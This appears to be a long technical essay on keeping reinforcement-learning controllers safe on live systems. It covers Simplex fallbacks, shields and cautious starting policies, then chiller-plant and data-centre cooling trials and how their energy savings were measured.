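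Control engineers had used a similar arrangement since the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose line manager refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the control program had stopped production. Critical systems often run several computers and follow the majority, but this makes upgrades difficult. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect, and upgrading the majority lets any new bug take control.

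The Simplex architecture runs a complex new controller alongside a simple, trusted one. The new controller stays in charge only while the simple one could still take over safely. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues demonstrated it on a process that deposits thin films in chip manufacturing.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its simple secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Engineers then have to prove only that the secondary controller could recover from the result of any command the normal controller gives, not that every command is correct.

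The main controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground by taking over from the pilot with a preset roll and pull-up. Engineers still use this design for learned controllers, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) combines it with newer methods of predicting when to switch.

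### How a rescue can fail

The fallback has to be able to recover from every state in which it takes over, and the trigger has to fire early enough for that recovery to be possible. The learner also has to be penalized when the fallback takes over.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates recovery with a rover whose fallback policy only brakes. The rover's stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its maximum deceleration. If a is 1 metre per second squared, the rover needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second and 8 metres to stop from 4 metres per second. If the fallback always took over 5 metres from an obstacle, the rover would stop in time at the lower speed but crash at the higher one.

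A fallback policy can also take over too late for the server to recover. Suppose a server handles 100 requests a second and users reload a page after waiting more than two seconds, which happens once the backlog exceeds 200. If reloading raises arrivals from 90 to 110 a second, a fallback triggered at 100 waiting requests can still clear the queue, but one triggered at 250 can't, because requests are by then arriving faster than the server can handle them. The shortest-queue rule can likewise drain the queues only while demand is below the servers' total capacity. If a bad setting has hung a database or frozen a pipe, switching policies won't undo the damage.

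Delayed measurements leave the fallback less time to act. Suppose the server runs out of memory at 600 waiting requests, and the worst action stops it completely, so the backlog grows by 90 requests a second. If readings arrive five seconds late, up to 450 requests can accumulate before the fallback reacts, so the trigger must be no higher than 150. With a seven-second delay, up to 630 can accumulate, so no trigger would be early enough.

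The rule for returning control to the learner also matters. If the fallback returned control as soon as the backlog fell to 99, a learner that repeated its bad action would push the backlog back to 100 in a tenth of a second. Control would switch between them ten times a second, with about 100 requests always waiting. If the fallback keeps control until the queue is empty, it takes over from this learner at most once every 20 seconds.

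According to Phan and colleagues, the traditional Simplex design never returns control to the learner after the fallback takes over, which prevents rapid switching but means that a single trigger stops the learner permanently. They suggest returning control when the system is far from the conditions that trigger the fallback, or when a short simulation shows that the learner wouldn't trigger it again soon. The simulation requires a model of the system, which the owner of a live server may not have.

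Phan and colleagues also compared two ways of training learners to balance a simulated pendulum while a safe controller corrected dangerous actions. Some learners trained on the corrected actions as if they had chosen them, with no penalty for being corrected, and then continued the trial. Others recorded their own dangerous action with a large penalty, and the safe controller ended the trial.

In tests from 1,000 random starting positions, the learners that had trained on the corrections chose an unrecoverable action every time, while the penalised learners never did. The penalty may not explain the whole difference, because only the penalised learners' trials ended after a dangerous action. But the result shows that a learner can train for a million steps without an accident and still be unsafe once its actions are no longer corrected.

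### Shields that block single actions

A shield stops an unsafe action before it reaches the system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions. One gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses.

Engineers compute the shield in advance from a safety rule and a rough model of the system. A rule might require a valve to stay open for at least three seconds after it opens. The shield must also intervene early enough to prevent a violation. To keep a car from driving off a cliff, for example, it must slow the car long before the edge. When no intervention is needed, the learner can choose any action.

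The rough model can leave out much detail, but it must include every dangerous behaviour the real system is capable of, so shields are suited to known dangers. OnlineTune's rule that memory buffers must fit into the machine's memory works like a shield, as do some of a cooling plant's own safety checks. In the queue example, however, the shield's model would have to include the fact that the bad action cuts capacity to 80, which is what the learner is meant to discover. Training wheels can respond to a growing queue without a model of its cause.

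### Starting from a cautious policy

The fallback can also give the learner a starting point. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., ICLR 2026) introduces SOOPER, an algorithm that starts from a safe policy with modest performance. This policy can come from logs or an inaccurate simulator. SOOPER improves on it and returns to it when necessary.

SOOPER has a budget for the expected harm in each episode (one attempt at the task). Before each action, it adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further harm if the learner takes the action and the cautious policy then takes over. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over before the learner acts.

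Suppose the harm budget is 10 and the harm so far is 4. If the pessimistic estimate of harm from the next action is 5, the total is 9 and the learner may proceed. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over. The estimate includes a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as data accumulate, so the learner is gradually allowed to take more actions.

The learner practises in a model built from its own data. A practice run ends wherever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the learner receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned from there. The penalty for a rescue is therefore the reward the learner gives up, so nobody has to choose a number like 500. When Wendl and colleagues stopped ending practice runs this way, the learner had no signal that it was relying on rescues, and its harm stayed high in two simulated tasks.

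They prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the expected harm stays within the budget in every episode. For sufficiently smooth systems, the average shortfall from the best safe policy also shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that:

- random disturbances follow a normal distribution;
- the system's response, the rewards and the harm all change smoothly, within known limits;
- the user knows a limit on the roughness of the system's response, the same quantity that SafeOpt's users struggle to supply;
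- the cautious policy is safe under every version of the system that the initial knowledge allows.

The last assumption is a strong one for a live server, because somebody has to know the range of possible behaviour before learning begins.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy was trained in a simulator. Over five training runs, the car ended up earning about twice the cautious policy's reward, and the average harm stayed within the budget throughout. They then did five more runs with a cautious policy trained on about ten minutes of real driving, and the car again improved without exceeding the budget. That driving data came from the simulator-trained policy, so both experiments depended on simulation.

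The choice of fallback also affected how fast the learner improved. In a simulated navigation task, a fallback that only braked kept the robot within its budget but slowed learning. Learners that started from scratch failed to solve the task in 200 episodes, even with a fallback.

These results are good evidence that a learner can improve on a cautious policy on real hardware, but a live server is harder because SOOPER needs a reset after each episode. Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work. SOOPER's guarantee, like that of Vignola and colleagues, covers only expected harm. Vignola and colleagues, whose later paper shares several authors with SOOPER's, criticise methods like SOOPER for being too cautious and for using exploration bonuses that need careful tuning.

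### Keeping a learner stable on real robots

A good starting policy can get worse when it begins to learn on the real system. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a race car. All of the robots started with policies trained in simulation.

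The learner had a critic, which estimates how good each action is, and an actor, which chooses actions based on those estimates. A critic trained in simulation overrates some actions on the real robot. The actor then chooses those actions more often, which takes the robot into unfamiliar situations where the critic is even less accurate. This is the "downward spiral" that As and colleagues describe.

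Their most important remedy was to update the actor once for every 20 critic updates, and in smaller steps. If each update removes 10% of the critic's error, 90% remains after one update but only 12% after 20. On all three robots, learners that updated the actor and critic at the same rate failed to improve. With the slower actor, the arm learned to grasp and lift a cube almost every time after about ten minutes of training, including resets.

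Old data also mattered for the four-legged robot and the car, but the arm learned well without it. Training began with an equal mix of old and new data and gradually shifted to new data alone. If no old data were available, the robot could first run its starting policy unchanged for a few episodes to collect some.

The owner of a live server could copy these steps by keeping the baseline controller's logs in the training data, running the starting policy unchanged at first, and then changing it slowly. Mao and colleagues' load balancer discards the data collected while the fallback is in control, because its learning method can use only data from its own policy. The robots' method can learn from another policy's data, so it could use those records. However, nobody in the robot study tested this on a server, and people reset the robots between episodes and kept them safe while they learned.

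## Chiller plants in two buildings

The cooling plant of a large building runs for months without a reset, whereas a robot can go back to its starting position after each attempt. DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building control systems, let a learner run two such plants while people were using the buildings. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus. The other served a single building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) explains that there was no accurate simulator to train on. The learner started from logs and what the plants' managers knew, then learned from its own decisions.

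### How the plant works

A chiller plant cools water and pumps it around the building, where it absorbs heat from the air. The warmed water returns to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine that moves the heat into a second loop of water. This second loop carries the heat to cooling towers outside, where some of the water evaporates and the rest cools. In cold weather, some plants can switch off the refrigeration and use outside air to cool the water, which engineers call free cooling.

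Running the towers harder uses more power, but it makes the water in the second loop colder, so the chillers need less power to push heat into it. The best balance depends on the weather, the building's demand for cooling, and how many machines are running.

These choices normally follow a set of rules called the sequence of operations, which engineers write from experience and basic physics. The rules specify when each machine switches on and off and what its setpoint is. A setpoint is a target that the machine's own controller tries to reach, such as 45°F (about 7°C) for the water leaving a chiller.

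These rules were the baseline controller and the fallback in both experiments. The learner could act only after an operator flipped a switch. Control went back to the rules automatically if the learner broke a limit by too much or failed to produce an action, and either team could turn the learner off at any time. While in control, the learner chose 12 settings every five minutes, including the temperature of each chiller's water and the number of pumps and towers. Its reward was minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

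### From recommendations to direct control

Google had already handed the cooling of its own data centres over to software in two steps. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first step, in which the software only gave advice. Evans and Gao trained groups of neural networks on historical readings from thousands of sensors. One group predicted how efficiently the site would use energy. Two others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would stay within limits. In a live test, the recommendations reduced the energy used for cooling by 40%, although the published graph covers only one typical day.

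The operators learned some new practices from the advice, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether the software could achieve similar savings without manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that followed, which set the equipment directly. It discarded any action it had low confidence in and checked the rest against a list of limits from the operators. The local control system then checked each action against its own limits, and the operators could take back control at any time.

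Savings under direct control rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. The baseline was the site's historical performance, and the nine months included a change of season. One operator was impressed that the software used winter conditions to produce unusually cold water, so the weather may explain part of the rise.

Starting with recommendations is sensible in a cold start, because a person can stop a bad action before it reaches the plant. This only works while people have time to read the recommendations, which is difficult if a new one arrives every five minutes.

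The two commercial plants were harder to control than a data centre. The learner had to coordinate several chillers, and the demand for cooling changed as people came and went.

### Logs in which the settings hardly changed

Luo and colleagues had less than a year of logs from the sequence of operations, or up to about 100,000 records at one every five minutes. Even that many records were of limited use, because the rules always respond to the same situation in the same way and many settings never changed during that time.

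Suppose the rules always set the towers to supply water at 75°F, and the plant uses 300 kilowatts on mild days and 600 on hot ones. A network can predict the power in every record from the weather alone. Its error on the logs will be small even if it would predict the same power with the towers set to 70°F. A controller chooses a setting by comparing the predicted power for each one, so its choice is arbitrary if the predictions are all the same. The early models had this problem, and their predictions often didn't depend on the settings at all.

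A model built from logs can also get the direction of an effect wrong. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of a hotel's cooling that looked up the most similar moments in the hotel's logs. The chilled-water valves had opened when rooms were hot, so open valves coincided with hot rooms in the logs. For some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling that an open valve causes. The team abandoned the simulator and now trains directly on the recorded effects of each command.

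A learner gets better data once it controls the plant, because it varies the settings. But it gets only about 300 records a day, or about 4,000 in two weeks. It has to work out the effects of 12 settings in changing weather from those records, and the managers expected it to match the rules within a few weeks.

### Unit tests for a model

Programmers use unit tests to check that one small part of a program gives the expected result. Luo and colleagues wrote similar tests for their networks. For each test, they:

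1. chose a relationship that cooling experts understood, such as the effect of running too many chillers;
2. estimated its size from logs recorded under similar conditions;
3. took one recorded moment, changed a single setting and left everything else alone;
4. compared the change in the network's prediction with the expected change.

The logs showed, for example, that two chillers use more power than one when the building needs 200 tons of cooling, but less when it needs 800. (A ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed.) Another test raised or lowered a chiller's setpoint of 42°F by half a degree.

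Suppose the plant is running two chillers at low demand, and switching one off would save 40 kilowatts. A network that ignores the number of chillers predicts no change, so it is wrong by 40 kilowatts. A network that predicts a saving of 30 is wrong by only 10, and would be the better choice for a controller even if it predicted the logged data slightly less well.

The team ended up with a few dozen relationships and combined the errors into one score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. They then improved the score by giving the networks only 50 of the 176 available readings. They chose readings that mattered for the predictions but were unlikely to stand in for a setting. Each group of predictions also had its own inputs. A prediction of water flow might need only the flow setpoint and a few readings near the pump, while a prediction of energy use needs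 almost every setting. The team accepted that these changes sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error.

Even so, the networks didn't learn how energy use depended on the number of condenser pumps, which move water through the second loop and use a lot of power. The team therefore trained only on records from when the learner was in control and discarded those from the rules, even though there were about ten times as many. Offline reinforcement learning can't do this because it uses logs alone. The first policy presumably still came from the rules' logs, since no other records existed yet.

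Unit tests can check only what somebody already knows, so a network could pass them all and still be wrong about a combination of settings no one had tried. This matters because some of the savings came from settings the rules didn't use.

### Choosing among 100,000 actions

The learner used ten networks with the same structure, but each started from different random weights and was trained on the data in a different order. For any proposed action, each network predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value of every reading that had a limit. The learner used the average of the ten predictions as its estimate and their standard deviation to measure how much they varied.

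Every five minutes, the learner did the following:

1. It generated about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied all the limits on settings. Most were close to the current settings, and a few were further away.
2. It predicted the power and the limited readings for each candidate.
3. It removed every candidate that might break a limit on a reading, after adding one standard deviation to the prediction as a precaution. (For a lower limit, it subtracted one.)
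4. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest power, again after adding one standard deviation.
5. In 5% of decisions, it explored instead, by picking at random from the remaining candidates. The draw favoured low predicted power and high uncertainty.

The team retrained the networks each day with the latest data. At an exploration rate of 5%, the learner took about 14 exploratory actions a day, and these had to pass the same checks as its other actions.

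The table illustrates this with three candidates and a 45°F limit on peak water temperature. The number after each ± is one standard deviation.

| Candidate | Power (kW) | Cautious power | Peak temperature (°F) | Cautious temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 10 | 410 | 44.0 ± 0.5 | 44.5 | Allowed |
| B | 380 ± 15 | 395 | 44.5 ± 0.4 | 44.9 | Chosen |
| C | 360 ± 40 | 400 | 45.2 ± 0.5 | 45.7 | Removed |

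C has the lowest predicted power, but the learner removes it because of its temperature. The learner would have chosen B over C anyway, because the networks disagree so much about C's power. The result depends on the amount of caution. With two standard deviations, B's cautious temperature would be 45.3°F, so the learner would remove B too. A would just pass at 45.0°F, and the plant would use 20 kilowatts more than with B.

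One standard deviation is a small margin. If the prediction errors were normally distributed with the deviations in the table, B would break the limit about one time in nine. That rate may be acceptable for water temperature, since the managers tolerated small violations of the limits on readings, but it wouldn't be for a limit that protects equipment from damage.

The deviation also measures only how much the networks' predictions differ, not how wrong they are. If all ten networks had learned to ignore the same setting, their predictions could be close together and still be wrong. Making the formula more cautious would not catch this kind of error, but the unit tests could.

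### Turning managers' knowledge into limits

The managers could quickly recognize a problem when they saw one, but they had never had to list every possible problem in advance in terms a program could use. After many discussions, the teams arrived at 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the readings.

The learner could keep settings within their limits by never proposing an action that broke one, but it couldn't guarantee the same for readings, which depended on the weather and on earlier actions. Luo and colleagues considered penalties for breaking the limits on readings, but found it very hard to get anyone to say how large each penalty should be. They therefore removed risky actions instead of weighing them against energy savings.

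Some limits were complicated. The maximum for one temperature depended on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the manager. Other limits were simple but conflicted with each other. For example, a controller might have to run at least two pumps, send at least 1,000 gallons a minute through each, and keep the total flow below 1,800. Each limit might look reasonable to the person who wrote it, but no action satisfies all three.

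The engineers discovered real conflicts when the learner had no actions left to choose from. They found other mistakes by comparing its decisions with those of the rule-based controller. Several times, the rule-based controller had taken an action that the learner would also have taken if its limits had allowed it. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Trane helped relax these limits. In one experiment, the learner stayed within the limits on readings about as often as the rule-based controller did.

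An owner could find many such mistakes before the first day by checking the old logs against the new limits. If the existing rules break a limit every afternoon and nobody complains, the limit is probably too tight. Missing limits are harder to find this way and more dangerous, because the existing rules may never have come near the situation a missing limit should prevent, while a learner that searches 100,000 actions for the lowest power may well find it.

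To protect the chillers, the plant could switch them on or off only once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers therefore also used the managers' knowledge to write rules for the number of chillers, and let the learner choose the other settings. They left out the order in which the chillers start, because it can change only every few weeks.

### Drifting sensors and ageing chillers

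Chillers lose efficiency over months or years as scale and dirt build up inside them, and recover it at once when someone cleans them. Temperature sensor readings drift slowly and then jump when someone recalibrates the sensors. During the experiments, engineers also made several changes to the software that turned the learner's choices into commands for the equipment.

The learner compensated for one faulty temperature reading. The water supplied to the building could be no warmer than 45°F, as measured by a sensor in the main pipe. A sensor inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the pipe sensor, so when the chiller's setpoint was 45°F, the water in the pipe measured only 43°F. The learner learned that it could raise the setpoint to 47°F and still meet the limit.

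This correction is right only while the sensor error lasts. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor overnight, a setpoint of 47°F would produce 47°F water the next morning, 2°F above the limit. Daily retraining might not fix this quickly, because the networks trained on all the data collected so far. After 60 days in control, the first day with the corrected sensor would make up less than 2% of the records. The learner also can't determine which of the two sensors is wrong. If the one in the main pipe reads low, the water is warmer than the managers wanted. Maintenance staff should therefore report every recalibration to the people who run the learner, who can then discard or correct the old records.

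Many data problems were more basic. Some sensors were stuck on one value, some gave physically impossible readings, and some used different units from the limits. The team made a checklist at the first site, which made work at the second much quicker.

### A trial on alternating days

Weather and occupancy affect a plant's energy use so much that you can't learn much about the controller by comparing this month with last month. Luo and colleagues therefore alternated daily between the learner and the rules. A week has an odd number of days, so the controller that ran on one Monday didn't run on the next, and each got a similar mix of weekdays and weekends.

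They also dropped the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other. They then sorted the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and cooling demand, compared the two controllers only within the same band, and averaged the differences, weighting each band by the time the plant spent in it.

Each trial lasted three months. The learner used about 9% less energy than the rules at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept the buildings just as comfortable. Trane had improved the rules at both sites before the trials, so the learner was compared with better rules than most plants have.

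This design is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison, but two hours may not be long enough for heat stored in walls and floors to dissipate. If the learner left the building slightly warm at the end of its day, the rules would have to remove that heat the next morning. The comfort limits restrict the size of this effect.

How the savings are averaged could matter too. Suppose a plant spends half its time in mild weather, where the learner cuts power from 300 to 255 kilowatts, and half in hot weather, where it cuts power from 600 to 576. The savings of 15% and 4% average 9.5%, but total energy falls by only 7.7% because the plant uses more of its energy in hot weather. Luo and colleagues don't specify whether they averaged percentages or kilowatts. As in this example, they found that the learner saved more in cool weather and at low demand. They suggest that the learner has less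 choice about how to use the machines when they run close to full capacity.

For the same reason, a three-month result doesn't give a reliable figure for the whole year. The paper gives dates for one site, where the measurements ran from mid-July to the start of November, so they include no winter or spring.

### What produced the savings

The trials compared the complete system with the rules and didn't test any component separately. The team didn't have time to measure what the unit tests or the caution about uncertainty contributed, which would have required running two versions of the learner side by side for long enough to cover many kinds of weather.

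The savings grew during the trial, but this isn't clear evidence of learning either. Luo and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the networks had more data, the engineers fixed software faults, and autumn weather left more room for improvement.

Part of the saving may have been possible without a learner. The engineers' rules set the number of chillers, which is one of the biggest decisions in running the plant. The sequence of operations also used a constant setpoint for the water from the towers. The learner usually chose a lower setpoint, and the plant used less power when it was lower. An engineer who noticed this could write a better rule in an afternoon. As with the autoscalers, the fairest comparison would be with a set of rules that includes the learner's improvements. If those rules performed as well as the learner, the learner would still have been useful for finding the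 improvements.

Luo and colleagues concede that no standard algorithm would have worked without major changes, many of which required a detailed understanding of cooling plants. They list reducing this effort for each new building as future work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

### Commercial use since the experiments

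The closest commercial successor comes from Phaidra, a company founded by former DeepMind staff. Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024) covers Merck's largest manufacturing site, in West Point, Pennsylvania, where four connected chiller plants support vaccine and medicine production. The project repeated Google's two steps. For a month in 2021, the software sent recommendations for one plant to the staff, who carried them out or explained why not. Phaidra reports an energy saving of 16.2% compared with the plant's rules.

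Merck then approved direct control of all four plants, which took nearly another year to prepare. By the end of 2022, the software was in control 84% of the time on average. Energy use was falling, but the results were weaker than in the demonstration, and Phaidra's account gives no percentage. Phaidra says four separate controllers couldn't coordinate plants that shared one water system, and in 2023 it added a fifth to divide the load among the plants. That is plausible, but the demonstration may also have done better because it lasted only one month, in spring, and experienced staff screened every action.

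Phaidra has since started working on cooling AI chips, whose power use can jump from idle to maximum within seconds. A conventional controller responds only after the coolant warms up, which takes three to five minutes. Phaidra (2026) describes a learned controller that monitors the chips' power use and adjusts the cooling before the coolant warms up. In tests on live systems at NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave, the learned controller reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional controllers. CoreWeave is now extending it to the rest of its liquid-cooled data centres.

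Trane Technologies sells a different system, which provides autonomous control with software from BrainBox AI, a company it later bought. According to Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS collaborate to accelerate energy efficiency and building decarbonization* (2025), this software reduced energy use by nearly 15% at three grocery warehouses, and the companies planned to install it at more than 30 other sites. Trane is also returning to models based on physics. In August 2026, Trane Technologies (2026) announced a controller that uses such a model to predict a building's temperature and plan ahead. It saved up to 19% in early tests, over 3% more than BrainBox AI's existing algorithms, but it has not yet gone through field trials.

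The German drug maker Merck KGaA let software from Etalytics run the chillers, cooling towers and pumps at its Darmstadt headquarters. PharmTech's *Merck KGaA Reduced Cooling Energy by 21% Through AI Use* (2026) reports that the site used 21% less electricity for cooling within three months.

These figures show that companies now trust software to run working plants, but the vendors and customers who supplied them have an interest in the result. Few of their reports describe a comparison as careful as alternating days. *Building2Building* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 field trials of advanced heating and cooling control, which found inconsistent savings and little information about the cost of installation. That cost matters a lot if every building needs its own limits, tests and data cleaning.

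Live trials are still uncommon in research. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of control methods and found that 18 had used only simulation, while five had reached physical hardware or a working site. Ali and colleagues have not yet tried their hotel controller live. It runs in shadow mode on 104 units, recording what it would have done while the old controller stays in control. After testing it on 60 days of records, they concluded that it was fit to take control, but that only a live pilot could show whether it was better.

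Some newer products are designed only to advise operators. One is Phaidra's Prism, which Aligned Data Centers is deploying across its sites. Salivio (2026), in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*, describes Prism as a read-only system that looks for early signs of faults and answers operators' questions, but leaves control of the equipment to them.

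## A data centre cooled by a policy learned from logs

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that a group led from Tsinghua University in Beijing trained entirely on logs before letting it run the air cooling in two rooms of a large commercial data centre in China. The learner in the chiller plants also started from logs, but it then improved by varying the settings of a working plant.

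The rooms hold the servers of a video-sharing website. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, which use chilled water from a central plant to blow cold air into the aisles in front of the servers. Every five minutes, the controller sets the fan speed and water valve of each unit, which makes 22 settings in the room with 11 units. The air in these aisles has to stay below 25°C.

Before the learning system was introduced, each unit had its own PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. PID controllers, the standard feedback controllers in industry, respond to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Operators tune them cautiously to prevent overheating, and the controllers don't coordinate with one another.

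Zhan and colleagues considered simulators of server rooms too inaccurate to train on, and overheating in the data centre was unacceptable, so they had only logs to train on. The logs contained about 180,000 records over 20 months for Room A and 140,000 over 15 months for Room B, while research benchmarks often provide a million records for much simpler tasks. They also covered a narrow range of settings, because operators rarely changed the PID controllers' targets and some fans ran at almost the same speed for long periods.

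### Why untried actions look good

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from logs, without acting on the system during training. The policy can only beat the old controller by acting differently from it, so the learner has to predict the results of those different actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the subject, describes this as answering "what if" questions.

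Suppose that in one common situation the old controller ran the fans at 70% or 80%. The learner estimates the total future reward for each speed, with each later step counting for 10% less than the one before:

| Fan speed | Records in the logs | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 900 | 60 | 60 |
| 70% | 100 | 64 | 65 |
| 50% | 0 | 78 | 20 |
| 30% | 0 | 55 | −40 |

Fans use less power at 70% speed than at 80%, so 70% is better. The learner's network extends this trend to 50%, so the learner chooses 50%, which would overheat the aisle. A learner on the live system would try that speed, overheat the aisle and lower its estimate of how good the speed is, but an offline learner can't correct its estimate this way because it can't try the speed during training.

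The same thing can happen without a misleading trend. If the network's estimates for 20 untried speeds contain random errors, the highest estimate is probably too high.

The error then spreads to actions in the logs, because the value of an action includes the value of the best action after it. If running at 70% earns 6.5 now, its value should be 6.5 + 0.9 × 65 = 65, but the learner calculates 6.5 + 0.9 × 78 = 76.7. *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this extrapolation error and explains that it can accumulate so that the estimates never settle.

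### A model of the room

Zhan and colleagues first trained a model of how the room responds. They represented the room as a graph, with a node for each cooling unit and each sensor. Lines connect nearby sensors to each other and each unit to the sensors it affects. Without this graph, a network would have to learn from the logs that a unit at one end of the room has little effect on a sensor at the other. Adding the graph considerably reduced the model's prediction errors, especially several steps ahead.

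They also built in a condition based on time-reversal symmetry. The laws that govern a frictionless pendulum work equally well backwards, so a film of one looks normal in reverse. Heat doesn't behave like this, since a cold room never warms a hot server. Cheng, Zhan and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Look Beneath the Surface*. They acknowledge that friction and irreversible actions break the symmetry, and they use a weaker condition that nearly always holds.

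The weaker condition requires two networks to make equal and opposite predictions. The first takes the current state and action and predicts the change to the next state. The second takes the next state and the same action and predicts the change back. If the first network predicts that an aisle at 24.0°C will warm by 0.4 degrees, the second should start from 24.4°C and predict a fall of 0.4 degrees.

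The condition helps when data are few because many different models fit a small set of logs, and it rules out those whose forward and reverse predictions disagree. It also needs no measured outcome, so the learner can apply it to actions nobody has tried. If the forward network predicts a fall of 1.0 degree at a fan speed of 50% and the reverse network predicts a rise of only 0.2, at least one of them is wrong, so the predictions for that action are unreliable. Cheng and colleagues found that the method did much better than other recent offline methods on benchmark tasks such as simulated walking when they cut the data to 1% of the original.

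This condition involves less physics than its name suggests, because two networks can agree and both be wrong. If both ignored the fan speed, as some early models of the chiller plants ignored their settings, they would satisfy it perfectly. The stricter form of the symmetry can also hinder learning, as it did in some irreversible systems when *An Investigation of Time Reversal Symmetry in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) added reversed copies of recorded steps to the training data. But the weaker condition did help with cooling. Zhan and colleagues tested policies with and without it on a small installation of 22 servers and one cooling unit, and the policy with it was clearly more efficient at both low and high load.

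### Keeping the policy near the logged actions

The policy learns to choose actions that maximise

λ × (estimated value) − (proposed setting − logged setting)² − (disagreement between the two networks).

The second term keeps the policy close to what the old controller did, and the third steers it away from actions for which the model is inconsistent. The weight λ determines how much the estimated value counts relative to these two terms.

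The following scores for the fan example assume a logged setting of 80%, with speeds written as fractions and the third term left out. With λ at 0.005, a speed of 70% scores 0.32 − 0.01 = 0.31 and 50% scores 0.39 − 0.09 = 0.30, so the policy moves to 70%. With λ at 0.01, the scores are 0.63 and 0.69, so the policy picks 50%, which overheats the aisle. The disagreement term might prevent this, but only if the two networks happen to disagree about the 50% setting. The value of λ depends on a scale parameter, the only one that Zhan and colleagues tuned. They report that raising it within reason can save more energy.

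The temperature limits appear only in the reward, as a penalty that grows as the air in the cold aisles, or the air leaving a unit, approaches and passes its limit. The reward also falls as the valves open and as the cube of each fan's speed rises, since that cube is proportional to the fan's power. Multiplying the cold-aisle penalty by five or ten made little difference to energy use on the small installation, and the temperature stayed within the limit each time. Zhan and colleagues concede that a penalty may not be enough to ensure safety in unusual conditions.

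### From four cooling units to all of them

The data centre's operator first let the policy control only four units in each room, then six, and finally all of them. The software averaged the policy's latest five outputs before sending a command, so a single odd output could move a setting only a fifth as far as it would have on its own.

The table gives the electricity used by the air-cooling units as a percentage of the electricity used by the servers:

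| Units under the learned policy | Period in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PID) | 5–6 May | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| Four | 7–9 May | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| Six | 23–29 September | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| All | One to three days in autumn | 3.4% | 4.9% |

These are the savings of 14% to 21% that Zhan and colleagues report. To save about 16% of the whole room's cooling electricity, the four units would have had to cut their consumption by almost half, if all 11 units used equal amounts. This is plausible because a fan's power varies with the cube of its speed, so slowing it by a fifth cuts its power by 49% (0.8³ is 0.51). The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further.

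The percentages exclude the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that supply the water. In Room B, the air-cooling units used about 37 kilowatts and the servers about 617, so a 20% saving is only about 7 kilowatts. Opening the valves further could shift some of the work to the central plant. The chilled-water pump speed and water temperature hardly changed around two handovers from PID to the policy. These readings are reassuring, but they don't measure the chillers' electricity use.

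The PID baseline in the table is also weak, because it covers only 14 daytime hours in May. The full-control figures come from 24 hours in Room A and 55 in Room B, about six months later. Better evidence comes from two 14-day runs in Room B, the first with the policy controlling four units and the second with PID. Cooling used less energy under the policy at every level of server load. Because the runs were consecutive, they are weaker evidence than the alternating days in the chiller trials, but they make it hard to doubt that the policy saved energy.

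The saving may not have required reinforcement learning. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that classical gradient-based optimisation, which is transparent and suits smooth physical systems, is absent from research on data-centre cooling. On the small installation, Zhan and colleagues did compare their policy with a predictive controller developed at Google and several other learning methods, for six hours at each load. Their policy was the most efficient of the methods that never broke the temperature limit.

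### What 2,000 hours without a violation can prove

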